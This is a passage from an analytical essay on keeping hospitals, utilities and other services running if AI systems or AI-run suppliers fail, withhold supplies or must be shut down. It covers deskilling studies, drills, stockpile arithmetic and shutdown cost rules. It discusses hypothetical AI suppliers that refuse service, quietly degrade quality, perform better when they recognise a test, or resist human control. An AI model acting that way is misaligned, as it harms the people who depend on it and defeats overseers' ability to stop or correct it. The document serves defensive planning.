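People cannot be the fallback for some tasks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing an electricity grid, where equipment has to respond within milliseconds. The fallback there has to be simpler automation that works without AI, and engineers have to keep it installed and tested.

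### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021.

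After introducing the AI, the clinics turned it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each clinic to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

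Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it, a drop of about a fifth. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. When the doctors used AI in those months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both figures. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose by 74%. The doctors may have hurried, but there are no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous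 kind, found per examination did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

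| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 comment on the study, called this finding reassuring. But doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

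The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial would also have missed a decline in spotting very small growths. Its results for experienced doctors do not rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

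The Polish study is the better guide to the first days after a hospital suddenly loses its AI, and the Norwegian trial to the following months. A temporary dip of this size would be manageable. But doctors in both studies still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves, so neither study tested what happens to staff who hand an entire task to AI and get no practice at it.

Results from other fields suggest that the design of an AI tool affects how well its users keep their skills. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practiced with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not score lower. Airline pilots kept their manual flying skills fairly well but became worse at the mental work that the autopilot had taken over.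 A hospital could therefore ask its doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would give them daily practice.

### A simulation of regular practice

Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how skill and dependence on AI affect each other. Human skill, *H*, runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work that people give to AI. Skill changes over time according to

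*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.*

The first part of the equation is learning, which comes only from the work people still do, *1 − D*, and is slow when they know almost nothing. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as they hand over more work. The constants *α* and *β* set the speed of learning and forgetting, and the small number *ε* allows people to relearn a skill from almost nothing.

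In the model, people also delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate. Falling skill therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further. The researchers simulated a group of workers with an AI whose ability was 0.9 on the same scale, and then made the AI unavailable part of the time.

| Share of time without AI | Long-run human skill |
|---|---|
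| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

Removing the AI a quarter of the time raised long-run skill from 0.127 to 0.346, or 2.7 times. A planned AI-free day each working week had a similar effect, raising it from 0.159 to 0.305. (The starting point is slightly higher because this version already included occasional AI failures.)

These numbers come from a model, and nobody has measured them in people. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate for medicine to the Polish colonoscopy result, so the model cannot confirm that result and shares its weaknesses. They describe their main prediction, that skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of ability, as a hypothesis.

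Even if the model is right, the improvement leaves the simulated workers at a skill level of 0.346, only about a third of the maximum. They had to spend 40% of their time without AI to get above half. Working without AI plausibly does help, because practice preserves most skills, but a hospital should not use these figures to decide how many AI-free days it needs.

### Manual operation in Ukraine and Ireland

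In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies had to operate some equipment manually for months afterward because the attackers had damaged the devices that allowed remote control.

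The companies restored power quickly because their equipment still had manual controls and they still had crews who knew how to use them. A company that had cut either one to save money would have taken longer.

In May 2021, criminals encrypted many of the computers in Ireland's public health service, which shut down all of its systems to contain the attack. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and canceled many appointments. The attackers handed over the decryption key after six days, but it took until September to restore nearly all of the systems.

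A crew can close a breaker quickly and without much information, but treating a patient depends on test results, scans and medical history. In Ireland these were in the systems that had gone down. Hospitals kept urgent care going on paper, but paper could not replace the missing records. A hospital that wants to work without AI therefore needs copies of its records that do not depend on the AI.

Neither attack involved the loss of AI. A hospital whose AI supplier refuses service would probably keep its ordinary computers, which would make the outage easier to manage than Ireland's. But its staff might be out of practice at making the decisions the AI had made for them.

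### A 72-hour test without AI

One proposed test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. The most detailed version is for a chemical plant where AI chooses temperatures and pressures and decides which alarms operators see first. Separate safety systems can shut such a plant down without AI, but the test is whether people can keep it running, which matters to a water utility that needs its chlorine.

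The plant first has to define triggers for turning the AI off or limiting it to giving advice.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI seems faulty | Sensor data are missing, or pressures swing up and down after the AI changes a setting |
| The plant is close to its safety limits | Gas or temperature readings approach the level for an automatic shutdown |
| People no longer trust the AI | Its advice conflicts with what operators can see, or security staff suspect a break-in |

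A supplier's withdrawal of the AI would be another trigger, one the plant cannot choose. Some of the tests should therefore start without warning.

The plant also has to settle who has the authority to act. Under the proposal, the operator at the control desk can turn off the AI without asking anyone. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off, and the security staff investigate but cannot overrule an urgent safety decision.

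Permission to turn off the AI may not be enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts subway station. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the clearly marked stop button, which any of them could have used. Operators who have never turned off the AI in a drill may hesitate too.

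The main measurement is the time to safe manual control, from when the AI goes offline until people are holding the plant steady within its limits. A plant might set a target of 30 minutes and test whether staff can meet it in a simulator before trying on real equipment. It would also record how many errors people make without AI and what share of the staff have taken part in a drill. When the test ends, the AI should at first only make recommendations while people stay in control, so they can compare its choices with their own.

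Three days is a reasonable length for a first test because it is longer than most of the outages that hit large American organizations in November 2026. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists them, including a Microsoft failure of nearly 24 hours and a telecommunications fault that led airlines and other operators to cancel 12,462 flights in one day. The list also includes Workday, a payroll and personnel software company, which went down because of an unintended connection between its disaster recovery system and its main databases. A test should therefore check that the fallback is separate from the system it would replace.

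But 72 hours is far shorter than the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 or Ireland's four months, and a service can pass the test by working its staff too hard. Two people can cover one position around the clock for three days in 12-hour shifts. To keep this up with 40-hour weeks, the service needs

*people per position = 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 4.2,*

and more once it allows for illness and vacation. A plant with ten such positions could pass with 20 people but would need at least 42 for a long outage. The test should therefore also check the staffing plan for the following month.

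### A legal duty to keep essential services going

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, wants to make this kind of preparation a legal duty. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the people they serve a minimum level of service whenever someone stops the AI they use. The minimum would be far below normal, but enough to sort patients by urgency, authorize payments or keep the water supply going. Each sector would have its own rules setting the level.

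He argues that existing law contains no such duty. American rules for health data, power grids and banks require emergency and recovery plans, but none requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act allows developers to use backup plans to make high-risk systems robust, but does not require them to. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the homeland security secretary consider requiring a switch to a backup or an earlier version when an AI system has to stop.

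This is too sweeping for British banks, because UK rules already require them to keep disruption to important services within a set tolerance, whatever has failed. Perez's proposal would add a duty to their customers as well as to regulators. It would matter more for hospitals and water utilities, where a long interruption can kill people.

A tested minimum service that runs without AI would also make it easier for governments to stop a dangerous AI system, by reducing the harm a shutdown would cause. If hospitals cannot work without a model, officials may leave it running even when they think it is unsafe, because stopping it would harm patients. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

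Perez would also require institutions to keep offline copies of essential records that no AI agent can reach, and to test whether they can restore them. Ireland's experience supports this part of the proposal especially well. It is harder to say who would pay for the staff. A public hospital with a fixed budget could meet an unfunded duty only by cutting something else, so it would be tempted to write a plan and do nothing more. Regulators could prevent this by asking for drill results instead of plans.

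### The cost of drills and spare staff

The cost depends mainly on how low the minimum service is. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 customer questions a day. An AI assistant answers 8,000 of them, and 40 human agents answer the other 2,000, or 50 each, with help from a second AI tool. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, cite a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which such a tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Without it, each of the bank's agents might answer only 43 questions a day. The number of extra people the bank needs is

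*extra staff = questions it must answer ÷ questions per agent without AI − agents it already has.*

To answer every question, it needs 193 extra agents. If it answers only the most urgent 3,000, it needs 30.

| Plan | Extra staff | Yearly cost at $50,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| Full service, with spare agents | 193 | $9.7 million |
| Minimum service, with spare agents | 30 | $1.5 million |
| Minimum service, with staff from other departments who practice one day a month | 30 | $72,000 |

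If a long outage would do $30 million of damage that the minimum service could prevent, the spare agents are worth paying for when the chance of such an outage is above 5% a year. Borrowing trained staff from other departments is worthwhile at a chance of about 0.25% a year. The bank would have to accept delays in those departments during an outage, and it could not borrow people who were also needed for another fallback plan. Borrowing staff is still the best place to start for most services. Like the EU's reserved vaccine plants, these staff do other work until an emergency.

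Practicing without AI can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies with an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If a hospital performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and turns off the AI one day in five, doctors could miss adenomas in about 80 more patients a year. That number would be close to zero if experienced doctors gain nothing from AI, as the Norwegian trial suggests. Until the evidence is clearer, a hospital could have its doctors practice on recorded examinations with known results, which puts no patient at risk.

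Park and colleagues estimate that an AI-free day reduces office output by about 20% that day, or 4% of a week's output if staff do it weekly. That is a lot of work to lose for skills that the service may never need. It makes more sense to practise only the few tasks in the minimum service frequently and to test the rest once or twice a year.

Drills have to continue, however. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of workplace programs that train people to cope with stress. The average benefit was small at first (0.26 standard deviations) and had shrunk to 0.07 by later follow-ups. Manual skills may last longer, but a single training day is unlikely to preserve them for years. Liu and colleagues also recommend giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, to find out whether the AI is helping them learn or only making up for skills they lack.

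Preparing to run without AI is cheapest for services that still employ people who did the work before AI, because those people need only refresher practice and can teach the others. Services could also pay them a small yearly fee to remain available after they retire. Once they are gone, a service will have to train new people in tasks that nobody there has ever done by hand.

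## What the cases share, and what they imply for AI-run suppliers

The same questions apply to oil caverns, vaccine plants and repair crews: who holds the buffer, who pays for it, who can order its use, and how long it takes to deliver anything.

| Case | What is held | Who holds it | Who pays | Who orders its use | Activation time | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil reserve | Crude oil | Federal government | Taxpayers | President or energy department | Up to 13 days | Old wells slowed the release, and the worst shortage was of diesel |
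| US medical stockpile | Drugs, masks, antidotes | Federal government and vendors | Taxpayers | Federal health officials | Hours to days | Officials did not replace the masks issued in 2009 |
| US vaccine centers | Three standby plants | Two companies and a university | Taxpayers and operators | Federal health officials | Four months (goal) | Too little regular work; contamination |
| EU vaccine capacity | Priority at working plants | Four contractors | EU budget | European Commission | No emergency test yet | Other products lose their place |
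| Stinger missile | A mostly idle line | Manufacturer | US and foreign buyers | Pentagon | About four years | Workers had retired and parts were off the market |
| Arizona chip plants | Working factories | TSMC | Customers, with federal support | TSMC and its customers | About 12 weeks for a new batch in normal times | Chips went to Taiwan for packaging |
| Project Vault | Metals | Public-private venture | Members and investors, with a federal loan | Member companies | No emergency test yet | Firms outside the scheme have no claim |
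| Swiss compulsory stocks | Food, fuel, medicines | About 280 companies | Mostly customers | Delegate, then economy minister | Short, since sellers already hold the goods | Jet fuel stocks fell below target |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Manual controls and crews | Power companies | Power companies | Power companies | About six hours | Remote control stayed broken for months |
| Substitute AI models, 2026 | Older or rival models | AI providers | Customers | Each customer | Almost none for prepared customers | Some firms did not know where they used the lost model |

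### What the working buffers had in common

Most of the buffers that worked were part of routine operations. Swiss millers grind their reserve wheat into flour, and American flu vaccine makers update their product for new strains. The vaccine centers and the Stinger line, by contrast, had gone years with little or no work.

Several owners had stored something too many steps away from what users needed. Crude oil needed refineries, shell-filling plants needed steel bodies, and working chips from Phoenix needed packaging in Taiwan. A planner can check for this problem by tracing the goods from the warehouse to the patient or driver and listing who must act at each step. Any AI-run firm on that list could stop the reserve from being useful.

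Possession also mattered. Switzerland can order companies to sell their compulsory stocks because the goods are inside the country, whereas an American hospital that relies on a vendor's promise has only a contract. Importers had an even weaker claim to China's hidden fuel stocks.

Funding explains some of the differences. Buffers that relied on yearly budgets shrank in quiet times, as the mask stockpile did. A levy or a charge on each sale provides steadier funding, although Switzerland also cut its oil and food stocks after the 1990s.

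In nearly every successful case, other suppliers still wanted to sell. Foreign plants sent medical fluids by air to American hospitals after Hurricane Helene, and traders kept trying to ship fuel up the Rhine to Switzerland. The cases are therefore better evidence about problems with equipment, transport and paperwork than about a supplier that refuses to deliver.

### Matching each input to a buffer

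A hospital uses inputs that run out at very different speeds, and some of them cannot go into a warehouse at all.

| Input | Hospital example | Most suitable buffer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumables | Fluids, gloves, common drugs | Stock that staff rotate | Shelf life and space |
| Equipment | Infusion pumps, ventilators | Spares and people who can make repairs | Parts and software that only the maker controls |
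| Energy | Electricity, heating | Fuel and generation on site | Fuel deliveries |
| Software | Record systems, scan-reading models | Stored copies with machines to run them | Chips, staff and updates |
| Judgment and labor | Diagnosis, nursing | Trained people who still practice | Years of training |

Days of cover make little sense for equipment, because a hospital uses a pump for years and cannot know when it will break. What it can estimate is

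*expected failures = number of machines × days to replace ÷ average days between failures.*

Suppose a hospital has 200 pumps that each break once in four years on average, and replacements take 120 days to arrive. It should expect about 16 failures during that wait. Breakdowns come at random, so 16 spares would be too few almost half the time, while 23 would be enough about 95% of the time. If technicians can repair half the broken pumps themselves, 13 spares would be enough about as often.

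This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If the maker can disable all 200 at once by ending a software license, spares of the same model are useless. The hospital would need pumps that work offline, or some from another maker.

A hospital's backup generator is useful only while its fuel lasts. A generator that supplies one megawatt burns roughly 6,000 liters of diesel a day, so a 30,000-liter tank lasts five days, or about ten if the hospital halves its load. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on AI systems that escape human control, values electricity lost in long blackouts at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the generator prevents at least $240,000 of losses a day. The rate is an average for the whole economy and is probably higher for a hospital. Diesel can also run short, as it did in 2026, so solar panels and batteries are worth more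 to a hospital than what they ordinarily save on electricity.

For software, Shelby recommends putting a common interface between an organization's systems and its AI model, so that the organization can switch to another provider's model. This is easy when a hospital first installs the system and much harder once dozens of departments have built their own connections.

### A hospital group's fluid reserve

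Suppose a hospital group uses 10,000 bags of intravenous fluid a day and gets 60% of them from an AI-run supplier. It can save 20% of its normal use. If the supplier stops, a replacement starts delivering after 60 days and takes another 60 to close the gap. By the bridging rule, the group needs

*10,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) × (60 + 60/2) = 360,000 bags.*

The reserve covers 36 days of a 120-day disruption. The bags would weigh about 360 tonnes if each held a liter. The group uses 10,000 bags a day, so by always taking the oldest first, it can use and replace the entire reserve every 36 days, before any bags expire.

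These proportions resemble those in a real shortage. The Baxter plant that Hurricane Helene closed had made about 1.5 million bags a day, some 60% of US use, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Baxter Provides Updates on Efforts to Increase Access* (2024).

Hospitals were able to save a lot of intravenous fluid. Johnson, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*, studied 15,847 admissions at the University of Utah Hospital before and after it began to conserve fluids. Use fell 36%, from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5. Doctors gave patients drinks where possible, the hospital removed preselected fluid orders from its software, and the maternity ward cut its standard drip rate from 125 milliliters an hour to 50.

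Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change significantly, and patients went home about half a day sooner. The odds of acute kidney injury rose by about 10%, though severe cases did not increase significantly. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes could explain some of these results. Still, the results suggest much routine fluid use was unnecessary.

A survey by Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, found an average saving of 40%, but this figure is rough because only 17 of the 200 experts they contacted took part. The saving also depends on the patients. *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* reports that similar rules did not cut use among critically ill children. A hospital group should therefore estimate its savings ward by ward, and 20% is a cautious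 assumption for the whole group.

| Change to the example | Bags needed | Days of cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 36 |
| The group saves 36%, as in Utah | 216,000 | 22 |
| It saves nothing | 540,000 | 54 |
| New supplies take two more weeks to reach hospitals | 416,000 | 42 |
| Replacement starts after 180 days | 840,000 | 84 |

The two-week delay is realistic, since Baxter said its products normally took one to two weeks to pass through its distribution network. In other respects the real shortage was milder than the example. *IV fluid shortages worsened by Hurricane Helene likely to linger*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, says that Baxter at first sent its direct customers 40% of their usual amount of the most important fluids and raised this to 60% in October. A hospital that bought 60% of its fluid from Baxter and received 40%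 of that amount lost 36% of its total supply, almost exactly what the Utah hospital managed to save. Distributors initially received only 10% of their usual amount, so hospitals that bought through them had a much larger gap.

By December 19, less than three months after the storm, Baxter had restarted eight of the plant's ten production lines, about 85% of its former capacity, according to MedPage Today's *IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025*. No hospital in the survey ran out, but four of the 17 still had problems in March 2025. None of the backup vendors delivered enough to end a hospital's shortage, which suggests that a second supplier that also serves everyone else is a poor substitute for a stock.

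Few hospitals hold close to 36 days' worth of fluids. Before the hurricane, only two of the 17 had more than 30 days' worth in storage. One expert told Gorgens and colleagues that hospital purchasing was all just-in-time and that "we can't get these guys to plan more than 30 seconds in advance."

### Radiologists for the scans

The same group also needs 1,000 scans read each day, and an AI-run service reads 600 of them. The group can't stockpile diagnoses, so its only buffers are a model it can run itself and people who can read scans. If 200 of the 600 are urgent and a radiologist can read 50 a day, the group needs four extra radiologists on duty every day to cover the urgent scans, which means employing six if each works five days a week.

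The other 400 scans a day can wait, but delaying them creates a backlog, whereas fluid that patients turn out not to need is saved for good. After 120 days the backlog would be 48,000 scans, and some of the patients in it would have cancers that had grown in the meantime. To clear it over the next 120 days, the group would need eight more radiologists on duty every day.

The simplest arrangement is for the six radiologists to keep reading the urgent scans. They would read about 200 scans a day all year, which would keep them in practice. This costs more than letting the AI read everything, and if the AI is more accurate, patients should get its opinion as well. But a contract with retired radiologists would meet Shelby's standard for a real fallback only if they came in regularly to read scans, and the group would need at least several years to train replacements.

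### If all AI-run suppliers withhold together

The fluid reserve works because other suppliers still provide 40% of the bags and one of them, or a newcomer, can expand. If those suppliers are AI-run too and all of them stop, the gap doubles to 8,000 bags a day and the reserve lasts 45 days.

AI-run suppliers could all stop supplying a product at the same time without conspiring. They might use the same model and receive the same faulty update, or they might all find that another use of their plants pays better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that safeguards that appear separate can fail together when they depend on the same infrastructure or information. A hospital that buys from two suppliers may therefore have no backup if both rely on the same model provider.

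Competition offers some protection, because the first firm to resume deliveries wins all the customers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows the limit of this protection with a bargaining model in which AI systems that care nothing for people share resources with them only to keep receiving human help. Competition among the AI systems can raise people's share, but only up to the fraction of output that the systems would lose without that help. If they would lose 5%, competition cannot raise the share above 5%.

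The best response is to keep some suppliers that do not depend on AI and make sure people can take over a plant. A government could order a domestic factory to keep producing and send in a crew, if the machines have manual controls and somebody knows the process. If a faulty update caused the problem, restoring an earlier version of the software might be enough.

No stockpile is enough once all the human-run producers are gone. If building a new plant takes two years and production then takes 60 days to reach full output, the hospital group needs about 6.1 million bags, or 608 days of cover. If the bags keep for two years, the group could just about use and replace that many before they expired, but they would weigh over 6,000 tonnes. Few hospital groups would pay for this, and the new plant would still depend on others for plastic, power and machines.

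### If the reserve itself needs AI

A modern warehouse may use AI to track expiry dates, choose what to ship and plan truck routes. If that AI failed, a hospital could own 360,000 bags and still have trouble getting them to its wards. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem that recovery arrangements can depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace.

This is easy to solve for fluids. The group has to move 4,000 bags a day, about four tonnes, which fits on one truck. It needs only a printed list of what is where, doors that open with a key, and a driver who knows the hospitals. The group can check this by shipping a day's supply with the computers off. Simple goods in a few large lots are better for such a reserve than thousands of products that only software can find.

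A standby factory is harder to make independent of AI-run firms because it has many suppliers of its own. Suppose the plant needs 20 inputs, and each has a 95% chance of remaining available if AI-run firms stop selling. If these chances are independent, the plant has only a 36% chance of getting all 20. Storing ten of the inputs in advance would raise this to 60%.

A buyer can trace its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but nobody has a complete list beyond that, as the Pentagon found with missile parts. The best response is to run the plant for a week or two each year without any AI-run supplier and see what runs out. This test will identify the parts the plant uses daily, but not a machine component that breaks once in ten years. It also leaves out the power grid, which would need its own automatic controls that work without AI.

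### If the supplier outlasts the stock

A stock deters a supplier much better when a replacement is on the way, but a replacement may never come. If none came, the group's 360,000 bags would last 90 days, or 150 if it cut its use as much as the Utah hospital did. After that, the group could use only as many bags as arrived each day.

The group should therefore work out its minimum service in advance and make sure human-run sources can provide it indefinitely. Suppose 5,000 bags a day are enough to treat shock, severe infections and other emergencies. This is half of normal use, and about a quarter of the surveyed hospitals had cut their use by at least 55%. If human-run suppliers already deliver 4,000 bags a day, the group is short by 1,000 a day, and its reserve lasts 360 days instead of 90. That gives it time to find or build a source for the rest.

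Mohseni's model helps show why this matters even if no cutoff ever happens. It compares what people get from a deal with their living standard before AI and with what they would have if bargaining failed. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power has to offer people little more than what they would have without a deal, unless it must offer more to keep their labor and institutions going. If failed bargaining would cost people half of their former living standard, they might have to accept a deal only slightly better than the remaining half. Mohseni does not discuss stockpiles, but a buffer that reduced the loss to a fifth would let people hold out for about 80% of their former standard. A stock improves their position only until it runs out, while a permanent human-run source improves it for as long as it operates.

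In the model, AI can also reduce how much people need. If it makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter as much to live as well as before. They can get that quarter through ordinary exchange only if the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. Once the AI doesn't need people at all, every unit it leaves them is a loss to it. No reserve can restore the AI's need for people, so the only sufficient response to a supplier that loses nothing by waiting is not to depend on it for the minimum service.

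### If prices rise and quality falls without a cutoff

An AI-run supplier that wanted to favor some customers over others would have little reason to announce a refusal. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which covers power in the AI industry, notes that a company can apply pressure through licensing terms, through technical interfaces, or by deciding which customers to support and how to divide its capacity. Baxter divided its capacity in 2024 by giving children's hospitals their full orders and others much less. Most people would call that fair, but a hospital that receives 60% of its order can't tell from the delivery alone whether the supplier had a fair reason.

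Suppose the supplier sends 5,400 bags a day instead of 6,000 and blames the roads. The group makes up the difference from its reserve, which lasts 600 days at that rate. If nobody tracks the reserve, it could be half empty when the real cutoff comes. The group can prevent this with a rule that does not depend on the supplier's explanation, such as ordering from another source whenever deliveries stay below 95% of orders for four weeks.

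Quality needs regular testing. Each month, the group could send the scan-reading service 100 old scans with known diagnoses. If the service's accuracy fell from its usual 95% to 85%, the errors would rise from about 5 to about 15, which is easy to notice. The test scans should look like ordinary work, because the service might take more care with scans it recognizes as tests.

A gradual price increase is the most difficult version. If the AI-run supplier charges $2 a bag and a human-run supplier charges $3, the AI-run supplier can raise its price by nearly half before the group gains by switching. At 2% a month, this would take about 20 months, and no single increase would look like an emergency. The human-run supplier's price limits how far the AI-run supplier can raise its own, so the best protection is to keep a human-run supplier in business and able to expand.

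A reserve offers little protection against the higher price. The group could draw on its stock to avoid paying it, but the stock would soon run out. If energy and plastic have become scarcer because AI-run firms are bidding for them, the human-run supplier's price will rise too. The hospital then needs more money or priority from the government, and none of the buffers in the table can provide either.

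### If human producers fall behind

Most of these responses depend on human-run producers, which may become steadily less competitive. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons for this beyond the pressure to delegate decisions. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, while a new expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. And people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so a trade can decline before AI is good enough to replace it.

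Suppose the group buys 5,000 bags a day from human-run firms at $3 and 5,000 from an AI-run firm at $2. The arrangement costs it

*yearly premium = (human-run price − AI-run price) × bags bought from human-run firms,*

or about $1.8 million a year.

| | Today | AI-run price falls | Human-run costs also rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run price per bag | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Human-run price per bag | $3.00 | $3.00 | $8.00 |
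| Yearly premium | $1.8 million | $4.6 million | $13.7 million |
| Total fluid bill | $9.1 million | $6.4 million | $15.5 million |

If AI makes only its own products cheaper, the premium more than doubles but the total bill falls by 30%. The group can pay for its protection out of what AI saves it, so human standby need not become unaffordable as long as human-run costs stay roughly where they are.

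The last column shows what happens if they do not. AI-run firms may bid up the price of energy, land and plastic, and the few remaining human-run plants may lose the suppliers they shared with larger competitors. A government could spread the cost over all buyers with a levy, as Finland does, or promise to buy a fixed amount each year. It could also pay for training, because a guaranteed price will not attract workers if nobody teaches the trade.

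Even this would not be enough if citizens' incomes and tax revenue fell while the premium rose. A society poor relative to its AI-run firms could not keep outbidding them for the materials its own plants need. Buffers are cheapest to set up while human-run producers are still common, and a long purchase contract signed then could keep at least a few of those producers open.

### Doubts about withholding

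There are good reasons to think none of this will happen. Hospitals pay their bills, people own today's AI-run firms, and an owner who saw a supplier dropping good customers could change its instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about liability for AI agents, proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations. It accepts that such firms could come to control much of the economy but points out that people would still vote and regulate AI.

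Mohseni also concedes to skeptics that if AI systems can get what they want without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when cooperation ends. But he argues that this fails if an AI's goals are open-ended, because it will then want the same land, energy and materials that people do. Laws could still protect people, but somebody has to enforce them, and if the enforcer is another AI, that protection depends on whether it cares about people. As an example of what happens to a partner that is no longer needed, he points to the horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

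The horse comparison is less convincing for the near future. Horses did not own the farms, whereas people own nearly everything that AI systems now use. A joint refusal by AI-run suppliers in the next few years is very unlikely, if only because there are so few of them. A slow loss of priority as other customers pay more is easier to imagine, and it would not require an AI to disobey anyone.

The fluid reserve is worth having with or without AI-run suppliers. The University of Utah has tracked drug shortages since 2001, and Johnson and colleagues count the 2024 shortage of intravenous fluids as the tenth severe one to affect its patients. That is about one every two or three years, and AI played no part in them.

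The value of permanent human-run production depends much more on the risk of a permanent refusal to supply. If the premium is $4.6 million a year and the arrangement would prevent $1 billion of harm in such a refusal, it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of one is above about 0.5%. Anyone who thinks the chance is much lower than that would do better to buy only the stock.

### Making an emergency shutdown affordable

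People may also need to shut down an AI system themselves, and the same buffers would help then. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable. He gives priority to food, medicines and power. This reason for keeping buffers applies even if no supplier ever withholds anything.

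Suppose officials believe that an AI system might do $500 billion of damage if they leave it running. By a simple expected-cost rule, they should turn it off when

*chance of the damage > cost of the shutdown ÷ size of the damage.*

If hospitals, utilities and shops cannot work without AI and a shutdown would cost $100 billion, officials should order one only when the chance of the harm it would prevent is above 20%. If tested fallbacks cut the cost to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 4%. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule, in which the threshold for each level of response is roughly proportional to the damage that response would cause.

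Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization with legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it may still find it hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. Perez therefore wants the body that orders a shutdown to have its own plan for working without the systems it may stop.

Reserves and other fallbacks solve only part of the problem, because they cannot replace a way to stop an AI system that is causing harm. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked the technical means to carry it out.

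A cheaper shutdown also means more false alarms, because officials can justify ordering one at a lower risk of disaster. If they act at a 4% chance, about 24 of every 25 shutdowns ordered at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary, at $20 billion each. This can still be the right policy, but the public may lose patience after two or three false alarms. A government could also abuse the power more easily if a shutdown did little damage.

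Gruetzemacher also expects buffers to deter AI systems from resisting human control, because a system planning to do so would have to take the threat of a shutdown seriously. He limits this claim to systems deliberately working against people. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too quickly, he prefers circuit breakers that trip automatically, without waiting for an official's decision. Fallbacks would still reduce the damage from an automatic stop, and might make companies more willing to install the breakers.

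The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested." Tests could check whether a fallback would still work during the shutdown itself. When a supplier withholds fluids, electricity and telephones still work, but Gruetzemacher's stronger measures include cutting off computer networks and, in the worst case, electric power. The hospital group's single truck of fluids would then need enough diesel in the depot's own tank and a driver who knows the route without a phone.
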